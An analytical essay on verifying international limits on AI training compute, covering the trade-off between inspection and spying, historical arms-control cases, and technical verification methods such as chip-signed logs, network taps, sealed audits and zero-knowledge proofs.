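If monitoring revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, there would be no maximum on monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The agreement would not require perfect monitoring. The inspected state is strictly better off with the agreement than without it, so a high enough risk of losing it would deter cheating.

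This is encouraging for limits on AI, because inspectors searching for hidden chips will never reach certainty. In the model, states can reach an agreement despite this uncertainty. They fail to reach one when the need to protect the inspected state's other secrets keeps monitoring below the level that would deter cheating.

The result depends on generous assumptions, including that monitors can miss cheating but never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of false alarms to make little difference, but a high rate makes an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Even with only a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, an honest state has a 46% chance of at least one within a year. If every alarm ended the agreement, few agreements would last long.

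The assumption that a state will reveal its successful cheating also fits AI poorly. A state with a new missile may want to show it off, but one that had secretly trained a forbidden model might prefer to use it quietly and keep receiving the benefits of the agreement. The gain from cheating would then be larger than the one used in the inequality, so the minimum would be higher.

### What Iraq was protecting

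Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for years, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mostly protecting himself. During the 1990s the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the government.

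The places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam Hussein to open. His palaces were big enough to hide serious weapons work, but he lived in them, and a visit could reveal how his guards operated. Inspectors wanted to question the staff of the Special Security Office because it was responsible for hiding the weapons programs, but it was also in charge of his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

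This explanation makes obstruction weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is cheating, and that 80% of cheating states would obstruct inspectors. If only 10% of honest states would do so, obstruction should raise the government's estimate to 89%. If 60% of honest states would also obstruct inspectors, because they have other secrets to protect, the estimate should rise only to 57%. American officials seem to have reasoned as if few honest states would obstruct inspectors, though some intelligence analysts had pointed out that Iraq might be worried about its own security. Similarly, a state that kept inspectors out of a data center used by its intelligence service might be cheating or might be protecting other secrets.

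Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. This is harder to establish, because the trade-off explains Iraq's behavior better than it explains the American decision to invade. They cite the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that inspectors could have satisfied Washington, but that group had the help of an occupying army. The UN inspections of 2002–03 did little to reassure the American officials who already distrusted them.

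### Battleships, empty storehouses and missiles

The great powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about any new one.

The same governments failed to limit their armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so an agreement would have needed inspectors on the ground. The Allies knew that inspections could work because they had imposed them on Germany after the First World War. France wanted inspections in any new agreement on armies or air forces, but Britain and the United States opposed them.

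Britain's main secret was that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines. A government that had exaggerated its progress in AI would, like Britain, have a reason to keep inspectors away from its data centers.

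American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached an agreement in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that followed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which by then made it possible to count missile silos without anyone's permission.

Satellites were less useful against the mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American policymakers then worked out what Soviet inspectors might see under the same rule, including stealth technology, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. The final treaty gave inspectors access to far fewer places and used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of others. The United States knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under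 these rules, but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds. They came to suspect that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its waste and incompetence. Exposing these would be embarrassing but would hardly affect the balance of power. The maximum in the model therefore depends partly on whom a government believes. An AI company or an intelligence agency that says inspections would ruin national security may be right, or may be protecting itself.

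The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They are therefore important cases, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause 40% of arming. Coe and Vaynman inferred the severity of the trade-off from what officials wrote and said, often about talks whose outcome is known, and nobody can measure the minimum or maximum directly. There is strong evidence that governments worry about inspections as a form of spying, but weaker evidence about how often they would have reached an agreement without that worry.

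### Where AI data centers fall

Some technologies have a worse trade-off than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by a technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between the two. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need more access when a technology is hard to distinguish, and the same access reveals more about other things when the technology is highly integrated.

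| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian technology** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell from civilian technology** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

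Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons show why. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the United States could not work out how to prove that it wasn't one. A close inspection might have proved it, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing the kind of information an inspection would reveal could create an unacceptable risk. Three attempts to negotiate a ban failed.

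An inspector at a large data center could learn about much more than AI training, since the same chips may analyze intelligence, design weapons or run a bank's software. Nuclear plants are also hard to classify, because the same equipment can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but mentioned no risk to the rest of their security.

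Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect insurmountable challenges in controlling it. Their argument is about military AI systems, which they say nobody can distinguish from civilian ones without access to their inner workings. A compute threshold avoids that problem because it applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would need to tell a large run from a small one, or training from serving users.

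That puts data centers somewhere in the middle of the first scale. The largest are easy to see, and in this respect Daley finds them closer to missile silos than to the fermenters that can produce either vaccines or biological weapons. But an operator can switch chips from serving users to training without altering the building, so an observer can tell little about a data center's current use from its appearance. AI computing is close to the top of the second scale and probably still rising.

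A technology can become easier or harder to control over time. Long-range missiles became easier to control once states put them in silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this mattered for SALT independently of better satellite monitoring, so SALT's success supports two explanations. Satellites became harder to control, going from a few specialized uses in the 1960s to the dead zone within about a decade. AI computing may be changing in the same way. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become worth monitoring, and a hundred chips in an office block are harder to distinguish and more likely to be near unrelated secrets than a site that needs its own substation.

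The pattern in the table is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves, and only five cases are in the dead zone. They also left out technologies that are merely components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Their evidence therefore includes no attempt to limit anything much like AI chips, so applying their findings to chips is an extrapolation.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use them instead of whether states possess them. Other states can often see the effects of an action without inspections, but they find out after the damage is done. That delay might be tolerable for interference with a satellite, but it is a poor substitute for early warning of a dangerous AI model.

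### How better monitoring becomes better spying

New monitoring technology can ease the trade-off or make it worse. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, expects small satellites to make agreements more likely. The satellites collect information from outside a country's borders, and once commercial images show where a military base is, an inspection no longer reveals its location.

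When monitoring needs the other side's permission, Vaynman argues that it should give both sides "demonstrable control" over information, so that they can limit what monitors collect and check that the limit is working. A fixed camera gives the inspected state much of this control, because the state can see where the camera points and agree on its resolution. A human inspector allows less control, because the hosts can choose the route and confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers.

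Using AI to monitor an agreement can make it harder to accept, because an inspected state may know exactly which records it handed over but not what a rival's software can infer from them. The rival could reassure it by explaining how the software works, but that would reveal a valuable secret of its own. Vaynman concluded that AI would make arms control agreements less likely overall, partly because it would also help cheaters fake images and mislead sensors.

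Daley gives examples of what apparently harmless records about AI development might reveal. A series of reports on total chip use could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Reports of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is in an emergency. A rival could combine either with satellite images and job advertisements, and could also store the records until it had better software. So a government deciding what to hand over today has to guess what AI systems will be able to do with it in ten years.

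AI analysis can also reduce the need for access. A rival will use it on satellite images and intercepted messages with or without an agreement. If it becomes good enough at finding undeclared data centers from these sources, the two sides may need fewer inspections. Vaynman accepts that AI improves this kind of monitoring, though in 2021 she doubted its reliability. AI systems in 2026 are far more capable, which strengthens the case for relying on outside observation but also increases the fear of what an inspector's records might reveal.

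### Testing Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt about its compliance, and the doubt leads others to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it improves both detection and spying. If he is right, stronger monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach.

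Iraq, interwar Britain and both Cold War superpowers all limited or refused inspections because they feared spying. That fear is reasonable even if the inspectors are not spies, because a government might get hold of what they record.

How much doubt a restriction leaves depends on what other evidence monitors can use. In the earlier example of a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, satellites, power records, supply records and whistleblowers together had about a 92% chance of finding it. If the inspected state withholds its power records, the chance falls to 83%. That reduction may be acceptable if the state most wants to protect those records. If it also refuses to disclose its chip purchases, the chance falls to 72%, and a third refusal would cause a larger drop than either of the first two.

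Doubt is less certain to lead to new demands. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that already has enough monitoring to deter cheating doesn't need to ask for more. The United States kept asking for more access in Iraq, but in the INF talks it reduced its demands and accepted the remaining doubt. One difference is that Iraq had no inspectors in the United States. In the INF talks, the rules each side proposed for the other would also apply to itself, which gave it a reason to ask for less. An agreement between the United States and China would give both sides the same reason.

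Governments that plan for the worst may still raise their demands. An inspected state will offer almost nothing if it assumes that a rival can extract every secret from any record. The inspecting state, in turn, will never be satisfied if it assumes that every unseen building contains chips. Avoiding worst-case thinking is one of the lessons for AI that Panda (2026) draws from the history of nuclear verification in *Trust, but P(verify)*. Daley expects domestic opponents to encourage such thinking, because they can use any remaining doubt to demand a higher standard.

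Even if all the links in the loop hold, the demands for access may level off. Suppose a state refuses access to ten sites, and its rival responds by asking for half as many elsewhere. If the state refuses those too and the pattern continues, the total demanded is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20. If each refusal instead led to a demand 1.2 times as large as the last, the total would grow without limit. Daley gives good reasons to think the problems reinforce one another, but no evidence about how strongly.

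It is similarly unclear whether better analysis helps or hurts an agreement. Imagine that deterring cheating takes 20 inspections a year and the inspected state can safely allow 30. New software then doubles what inspectors learn about compliance from each visit, so that ten are enough. If it also doubles what they learn about other secrets, the safe number falls to 15, and the agreement survives with fewer inspections than before. If it quadruples what they learn about other secrets, the safe number falls to seven, which is fewer than the ten needed, and the agreement becomes impossible. The outcome depends on which kind of learning improves faster, and nobody has measured that for data centers.

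### Leaders who fear extinction and leaders who expect to win

Some advocates of a halt think the trade-off would matter much less if leaders understood the danger. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that governments that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would accept fairly invasive verification, and would adopt more invasive methods if milder ones left too much doubt. The institute's proposals include placing American and Chinese auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. The researcher cites American nuclear power plants as a precedent, since each must have two government inspectors on site. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, and a rival's auditors would be much harder to accept.

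In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a shared fear of extinction makes an agreement more valuable and cheating less so. In the last row of the earlier table, monitors needed a 93% chance of detection. If *S* doubles to 4, they need only 34%. If leaders also think a secret superintelligence would be worth half as much to them, because it might escape their control, the requirement falls to 3%.

These figures assume that each government knows how the other sees the danger. If a government feared extinction but doubted that its rival did, it would want much better monitoring, because it would consider a single missed project fatal. Fear on only one side could therefore raise the standard of proof instead of lowering it.

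The researcher imagines frightened governments threatening to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refuses monitoring, and calls this "verification at gunpoint". Such a threat may well persuade a country to admit inspectors, because refusing becomes more dangerous. But it also makes the inspectors' findings more dangerous to that country, because an attacker would need a list of its data centers. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 under threat of invasion and was invaded anyway. The researcher acknowledges that the political will for verification at gunpoint does not exist today.

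A government that expects to win the race outright is harder to persuade. As Daley concedes, it would have little reason to give its rivals warning. Coe and Vaynman's model allows an agreement even when the prize is very large, provided monitoring reveals no other secrets, because the other side can offer the leader at least as much as it expects to gain by racing. Such an offer is possible only if the two sides can divide what they are competing for. If the leader expects AI to give it lasting power over its rivals, they would have to hand over most of that power in advance in exchange for its restraint, and better inspections would not make that deal easier to accept.

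## How far monitoring can be kept from revealing secrets

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always reach an agreement if monitoring reveals only whether they are complying. Every real inspection also reveals other information, though some reveal much less of it than others.

Daley uses the term "filterability" for how well inspectors can separate information about a state's compliance from the secrets around it, in a way the state can confirm for itself. The state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

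A promise of confidentiality offers much less protection than a filter. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a training run stayed below 10^26 operations. The inspector reads the whole log, reports "yes" and promises not to tell anyone the rest. The laboratory cannot check whether the inspector has described its training schedule to an intelligence agency. Daley objects that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture". With a filter, the log goes into a sealed machine at the site, and only "yes" comes out, over a cable that the laboratory can read.

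The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require its joint technical body to give the United States and China everything the body received or generated, including inspection results. Each government's own analysts could then look for cheating that the body had missed, but each government would also receive whatever else the inspectors had recorded about the other.

AI companies face a smaller version of the problem when outsiders test their models. The testers do not want the company to see their questions in advance and have relied on contracts and promises not to log them. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a "double-blind" pilot that adds technical safeguards by running the test inside a protected enclave on the chips.

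### What nuclear inspectors agreed not to see

*If you can't trust then verify* recounts how, under the INF Treaty, American inspectors waited outside a Soviet missile factory and X-rayed containers big enough to hold a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors checked what left a plant in Utah. A quick look would not have been enough because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The inspectors did not have to see how the factory built its missiles, but they could count the containers that came out, and no adjustment to the X-ray machine could have hidden their number.

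Managed access applies the same idea to in-person inspections. Baker describes how this worked under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. The host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count the shapes under the cover without seeing the design. The host had already disclosed the missile's location, however, because both countries told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker expects AI inspections to require similar disclosures about sensitive data centers.

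Confirming that an object is a real warhead is harder because the evidence is secret. Radiation measurements produce a spectrum, a detailed pattern that can reveal what a weapon contains. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with a template from a known warhead, and shows the inspector only "yes" or "no". *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) sets three goals for such a check: to expose fakes, confirm genuine items and avoid collecting sensitive information.

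The barrier makes both sides depend on a box of electronics. The host fears that the box will store the spectrum, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to approve everything, so each would prefer to be the one who builds it. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American and Russian negotiators talked for decades without agreeing on a chip design that both could trust.

Another approach is to never record the secret. In the neutron-beam method, the inspector gets two neutron counts, one at energies where a chosen material absorbs neutrons strongly and one at energies where it does not. The equipment never produces a spectrum, so there is much less to hide, and the two sides have no digital hardware to authenticate.

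### Records that chips sign

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips over several months. One uses security features inside the chips. Another taps network cables, and a third uses external sensors to measure things like power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

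A chip can keep a tamper-evident log of the programs it runs. It first checks at startup that it is running approved software. It also calculates a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit, and signs the hash with a secret key. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but an inspector who holds it can later ask for the log and confirm that nobody has edited it.

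The verifier can learn from the opened records which programs ran, on how many chips and for how long. Some of this can leak even if the log is never opened. If 100,000 chips begin signing records for the same job at midnight on June 1, a rival who sees this learns when the laboratory started a large run.

Both sides also have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and trust that its key is protected. China and the United States might each distrust a chip from the other. Their caution would be reasonable, since researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its existing circuits, a change that standard optical inspection can't detect.

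Cloud companies already sell much of this technology to customers who want to protect their data. *Beyond Training* (2026) judges that companies could adapt it within two or three years if a regulator required signed evidence of which model had produced an answer. But cloud customers do not usually need protection against a state with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap between commercial products and ones that could withstand such a state remains substantial, though it is narrowing. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of the six approaches, but states might have to replace many existing chips first.

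Monitors can avoid trusting the chips by recording traffic at the data center's boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every cable that carries information in or out and hashing everything that passes. The taps would be passive splitters, which copy the signal by dividing the light in an optical fiber and have no electronics for either side to corrupt.

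A hash can confirm what a message contained but not exactly when it was sent. An operator who had secretly trained a model could therefore smuggle out its weights by delaying some packets of ordinary traffic, with a short delay for 0 and a long one for 1. Sending a trillion-byte model this way would take about 250 years at a thousand packets a second, or three months at a million packets a second. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway to erase such timing signals and messages hidden in the packets' address information. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

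### Rerunning samples in a sealed room

The hashes commit the operator to a record of its traffic but do not show whether the work was allowed, so someone has to examine a sample of the traffic.

*If you can't trust then verify* describes how a verifier could keep a computer inside the data center that sees all outgoing traffic but may send out only hashes. The operator calculates the same hashes and checks each message from that computer before passing it on. When the verifier later picks a hash to audit, the operator puts the original request and the model's weights into a sealed room on site, where computers belonging to both sides repeat the calculation. If the result has the same hash and the work was permitted, only a signed confirmation leaves the room.

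The design also has to prevent a computer from choosing its own random numbers, because it could hide part of a secret in them. Cankaya and colleagues use coin-flip protocols, in which the two sides generate the numbers together. In a simple version, each side seals a 0 or a 1, and then they open both at once. Matching numbers give a 0 and different numbers give a 1, so neither side can control the result.

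If a share *x* of the outputs breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks miss every violation is (1 − *x*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of the outputs break the rules, and 10,000 clean checks lower that limit to 0.03%.

*If you can't trust then verify* lists as an advantage that these numbers do not depend on the size of the data center. This advantage is smaller for limits on computing power, because the same percentage of work is more computation at a larger site. If every output takes the same amount of computation, 1% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s equals 1,000 H100s running full-time, which is enough to reach 10^24 operations in 29 days. At a site ten times as large, inspectors would need ten times as many checks to rule out the same amount of hidden computation.

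Sampling the traffic also misses work that produces no traffic. An operator could train a forbidden model for months and send nothing out. Baker and colleagues would look for this with compute accounting, using sensors such as power meters to estimate how much work the chips should have done. This would detect some of the hidden work, but the verifier would also learn how busy the site is.

Training is harder to check by sampling than question answering is. A verifier can repeat one answer on a few chips, but in a conventional training run thousands of chips keep exchanging results, so an audit might require the whole data center to return to the last saved version of the model and repeat the work. Some newer methods let groups of chips train separately for longer, and *If you can't trust then verify* speculates that inspectors might be able to rerun one group's share. The rerun would still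 have to match the original bit for bit, because even a tiny rounding difference would change the hash.

Technical faults could therefore look like cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that deterrence weakens if an operator can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, while an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. It proposes increasing disclosure after a mismatch until both sides know the cause. This is sensible, but it weakens the filter when the parties are most suspicious. An honest operator with faulty equipment would have to reveal more, and a verifier that wanted the operator's secrets would have a reason to dispute more results.

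*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the two sides would not need to trust each other's computers. The design relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring, and both sides would need to trust only analog components simple enough to inspect. They would still have to trust the locks, seals and cameras around the sealed room. The design is at an early stage, and many parts need extensive work.

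*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes putting specialized verification devices in ordinary data centers and sending confidential checks to a separate data center whose hardware both states had verified. According to the study, compliance with rules on data-center computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and external devices until research advances substantially.

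### Proofs that reveal only their conclusion

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A laboratory could commit to a model's weights, much as it can use a hash to commit to a log, and then prove something about the model while keeping the weights secret. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and international researchers, treat proofs, oversight and monitoring infrastructure as three complementary approaches.

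*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes several kinds of proof. A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output. A proof of training can cover every update to the weights. Other proofs cover a single property, such as whether the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops this last kind for language models. The auditor learns nothing about the committed weights except that they achieve the stated result, and the developer cannot substitute another model.

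A good score does not show how much computation the training took. Producing the proof takes the same amount of work whether training took a thousand steps or a billion, because the proof does not cover the steps. A proof of the whole training process could establish that a declared run used 9 × 10^25 operations, but it would still be valid if the laboratory had used other chips for a second run. Inspectors would need to account for the rest of the chip-hours, as they do when they rerun samples.

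Cryptographic proofs require less trust in hardware than the other methods, since the verifier can check the mathematics on its own computer. The parties still have to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software. The larger obstacle is that proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes repeating calculations at first and switching to proofs if they become practical.

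Some checks cannot be made confidential in this way, no matter how many resources are available. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, consider claims that depend on an outside source, such as an expert's judgment or a laboratory test. Suppose a company says its secret molecule passes a toxicity test. A buyer who repeats the test needs a sample, and could use it to work out the molecule's structure.

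The proof by Chiesa and colleagues uses an enormous table of random bits, with a row for each possible secret. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros. A dishonest prover could pick any row and act as if its entries were zeros, so the verifier has to look up entries in the real table to catch the lie. But the verifier must then know which row to check, and that row is the secret. The proof shows that no general method can avoid this conflict, even if the verifier is given much more time.

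This result does not rule out a confidential check of a compute threshold, because counting operations is an ordinary calculation. It matters more for a rule against models that experts consider able to help someone design a pathogen. Chiesa and colleagues' solution is to have the outside source, in this case an expert, sign each answer. The prover can then show that it has the right signed answers without revealing the questions. But the expert sees the secret, and the verifier has to trust the expert to answer honestly. The United States and China would have to find an expert they both trusted.

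### How harmless answers add up

Even a perfect yes-or-no filter can reveal a secret if the verifier asks enough questions. Suppose a rival wants to know how many of the 100,000 chips at a site do military work. Learning whether the number is more than 50,000 reveals little, but each further answer can halve the remaining range, so seven answers in all can narrow the number to a range of fewer than 800.

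No government would agree to answer that series of questions, but permitted questions can have the same effect. Suppose inspectors can ask for the total chip-hours used by any group of sites. They learn that twelve sites used 2.4 million chip-hours on Monday. They then ask about eleven of those sites, omitting one that belongs to an intelligence agency, and learn that the eleven used 2.28 million. The agency's site must have used 120,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of about 5,000 chips running all day.

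The inspected state could insist on fixed groups of sites, or round its answers. Rounded to the nearest half million, both totals are 2.5 million, so the difference disappears. But rounding could also hide almost 250,000 chip-hours a day. A cheat would need about 280 days to hide a run of 10^26 operations this way, but only three days to hide a run of 10^24. Answers can therefore be much vaguer under an agreement with a high threshold than under one with a low threshold.

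*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) studies the same problem in AI assistants that handle people's private information. Each disclosure may be harmless on its own, but the recipients can combine several to infer a secret, so the paper proposes a budget for total leakage. An arms-control body could try something similar, but it would have trouble setting the budget without knowing what else a rival's intelligence service had collected.

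Daley wants the technical body to test what monitoring reveals when someone repeats queries and combines the answers with other data. He points to recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He does not think this work shows that monitoring for an entire agreement can be filtered to protect secrets. He calls it conjecture that monitoring of the most advanced AI computing could protect them against a hostile state.

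### When an evaluator sees more than it can publish

Some inspections need more than a yes-or-no answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that rigorous checks of AI companies' safety claims require deep, secure access to information the companies do not publish. An evaluator with that access will learn things it cannot put in its report.

Suppose an AI company lets an independent evaluator use internal data to estimate how fast its models are improving. The evaluator publishes the estimate, but the company redacts most of the supporting evidence because it could help competitors catch up.

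The redactions protect the company's secrets from its competitors but not from the evaluator. That may be enough when a company trusts its evaluator. In an agreement between the United States and China, the inspector might work for the rival government, and redacting the published report would not protect secrets the inspector had already seen.

Because some of the evidence is redacted, readers can learn the evaluator's conclusion but have to rely on its judgment for much of the reasoning behind it. A government that distrusted the evaluator could dismiss the finding, and the evidence that would best answer its doubts might be among the parts withheld. Even with the redactions, a competitor can learn something useful from the estimate itself about how fast the company is progressing.

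### Secrets and sites beyond the filter

Checks in a sealed room cover only the work an operator brings to it, and a network tap records only the traffic on the cables it is attached to. Baker and colleagues therefore treat searching for hidden data centers as a separate task from verifying what known chips have done.

People and intelligence agencies can help find such places, but their information is much harder to filter. An engineer who tells an interviewer about a secret data center may also mention its military customers. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping whistleblower reports narrow and out of public view, which limits how far the information spreads. An intelligence agency chooses what to collect and does not tell the other side what it has chosen.

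Filters also cannot control what a rival infers by combining a permitted answer with its own intelligence. Suppose a sealed audit confirms only that a site did no large training runs in March. Satellite images show its cooling equipment working at full capacity all month, and business records suggest it has no commercial customers. The rival may reasonably conclude the site was running finished models for the government, even though the audit worked as both sides had agreed.

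## Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Suppose two governments agree that monitors have a 90% chance of finding a hidden data center of a certain size within a year. One signs an agreement to limit AI development and the other refuses, because they disagree about whether a 10% chance of missing the site is tolerable. Better data about the sensors would not settle that disagreement.

Gallagher (1990) studied decades of disagreement over how much doubt is acceptable in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*. According to Daley's summary of Gallagher's argument, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable standards but does not determine which one to adopt. Instruments have detection limits and measurable false alarm rates, so some standards are plainly too lax and others are impossible to meet. Politicians decide how much risk to accept between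 those extremes.

Gallagher found that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want the accord and think the drawbacks of monitoring are acceptable. Talks fail partly because rivals who inspect each other are tempted to cheat or spy, and partly because people who do not want significant limits make verification problems worse to block an agreement.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, similarly concluded that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable and which violations are significant. Even comparing past treaties involves such judgments. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, scored 31 arms control agreements on how intensive their verification was, using six measures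 such as the inspectors' access and independence. The ranking changes with the weight a user gives each measure.

Coe and Vaynman think this approach mistakes a symptom for the cause. In their view, domestic politics is difficult only because each side fears spying and so refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. If they are right, the hawks' objections should fade once a rival grants enough access. The history of nuclear test bans gives some evidence for and against this view.

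### Telling a moved goalpost from a fair revision

Moving the goalposts means raising the standard of proof after the earlier one has been met, without new evidence that justifies it. Governments sometimes have good reasons to raise a standard, so a tougher demand is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Three questions help to tell the difference:

- Is there new evidence, such as a violation or a newly discovered way to cheat?
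- Would the objector accept any standard that monitors could actually meet?
- Would the objector apply the same standard to both sides?

Someone who would reject every attainable standard of verification may still be right to oppose an agreement. They may think the limits would harm their country, or that even tiny violations are dangerous. But better monitoring will not change their mind, so the argument should be about the limits themselves.

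*Seismic verification of underground explosions* contains one such objection, that a verifiable ban on all nuclear tests is "a contradiction in terms" because no technology can offer absolute assurance that nobody has set off a very small explosion. The premise is true, but it was true before anyone built a seismic network, and no improvement to the network could answer the objection.

### Three inspections or seven

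In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

If one of 100 unexplained tremors in a year is a test, inspectors who choose among them at random have a 3% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. If seismologists can narrow the list to ten, the chances rise to 30% and 70%. Better seismology would have made the choice between three and seven inspections more important without showing which was right. Someone would still have had to decide whether a 30% chance of being caught would deter a Soviet test, and whether four more visits would reveal too much about Soviet bases.

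Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so compromising on five might not have produced a ban. The treaty they signed that August prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, because banning those would have required inspectors.

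Neither side had moved the goalposts. They had not yet agreed on a standard, and each was bargaining for the one it preferred.

### How each camp chose its assumptions about decoupling

A nuclear device detonated tightly enclosed in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If it is detonated in a large cavity, the pressure drops before it reaches the walls, so the waves are weaker. Hiding a test this way is called decoupling.

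Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports estimates from a 2012 US National Academies study of how much smaller a nuclear explosion can be made to look. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. The estimate for harder rock was a factor of 20 to 40.

The choice of factor makes a large difference. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization's worldwide sensor network can detect test explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). The table multiplies that figure by each factor.

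| Assumed effect of the cavity | Explosion that would look like 500 tonnes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 kilotons |
| 20 times smaller | 10 kilotons |
| 40 times smaller | 20 kilotons |
| 70 times smaller | 35 kilotons |

A critic can use the last row to argue that a state could secretly test a weapon twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But a bigger explosion needs a bigger cavity, and the state would have to dig it without attracting attention, dispose of the rubble and keep radioactive gas from escaping. A supporter who considers this impractical may prefer the first row.

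Daley writes that opponents in the test-ban debates stressed the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard the evasion would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Decoupling was a real technique, and both sides had technical arguments.

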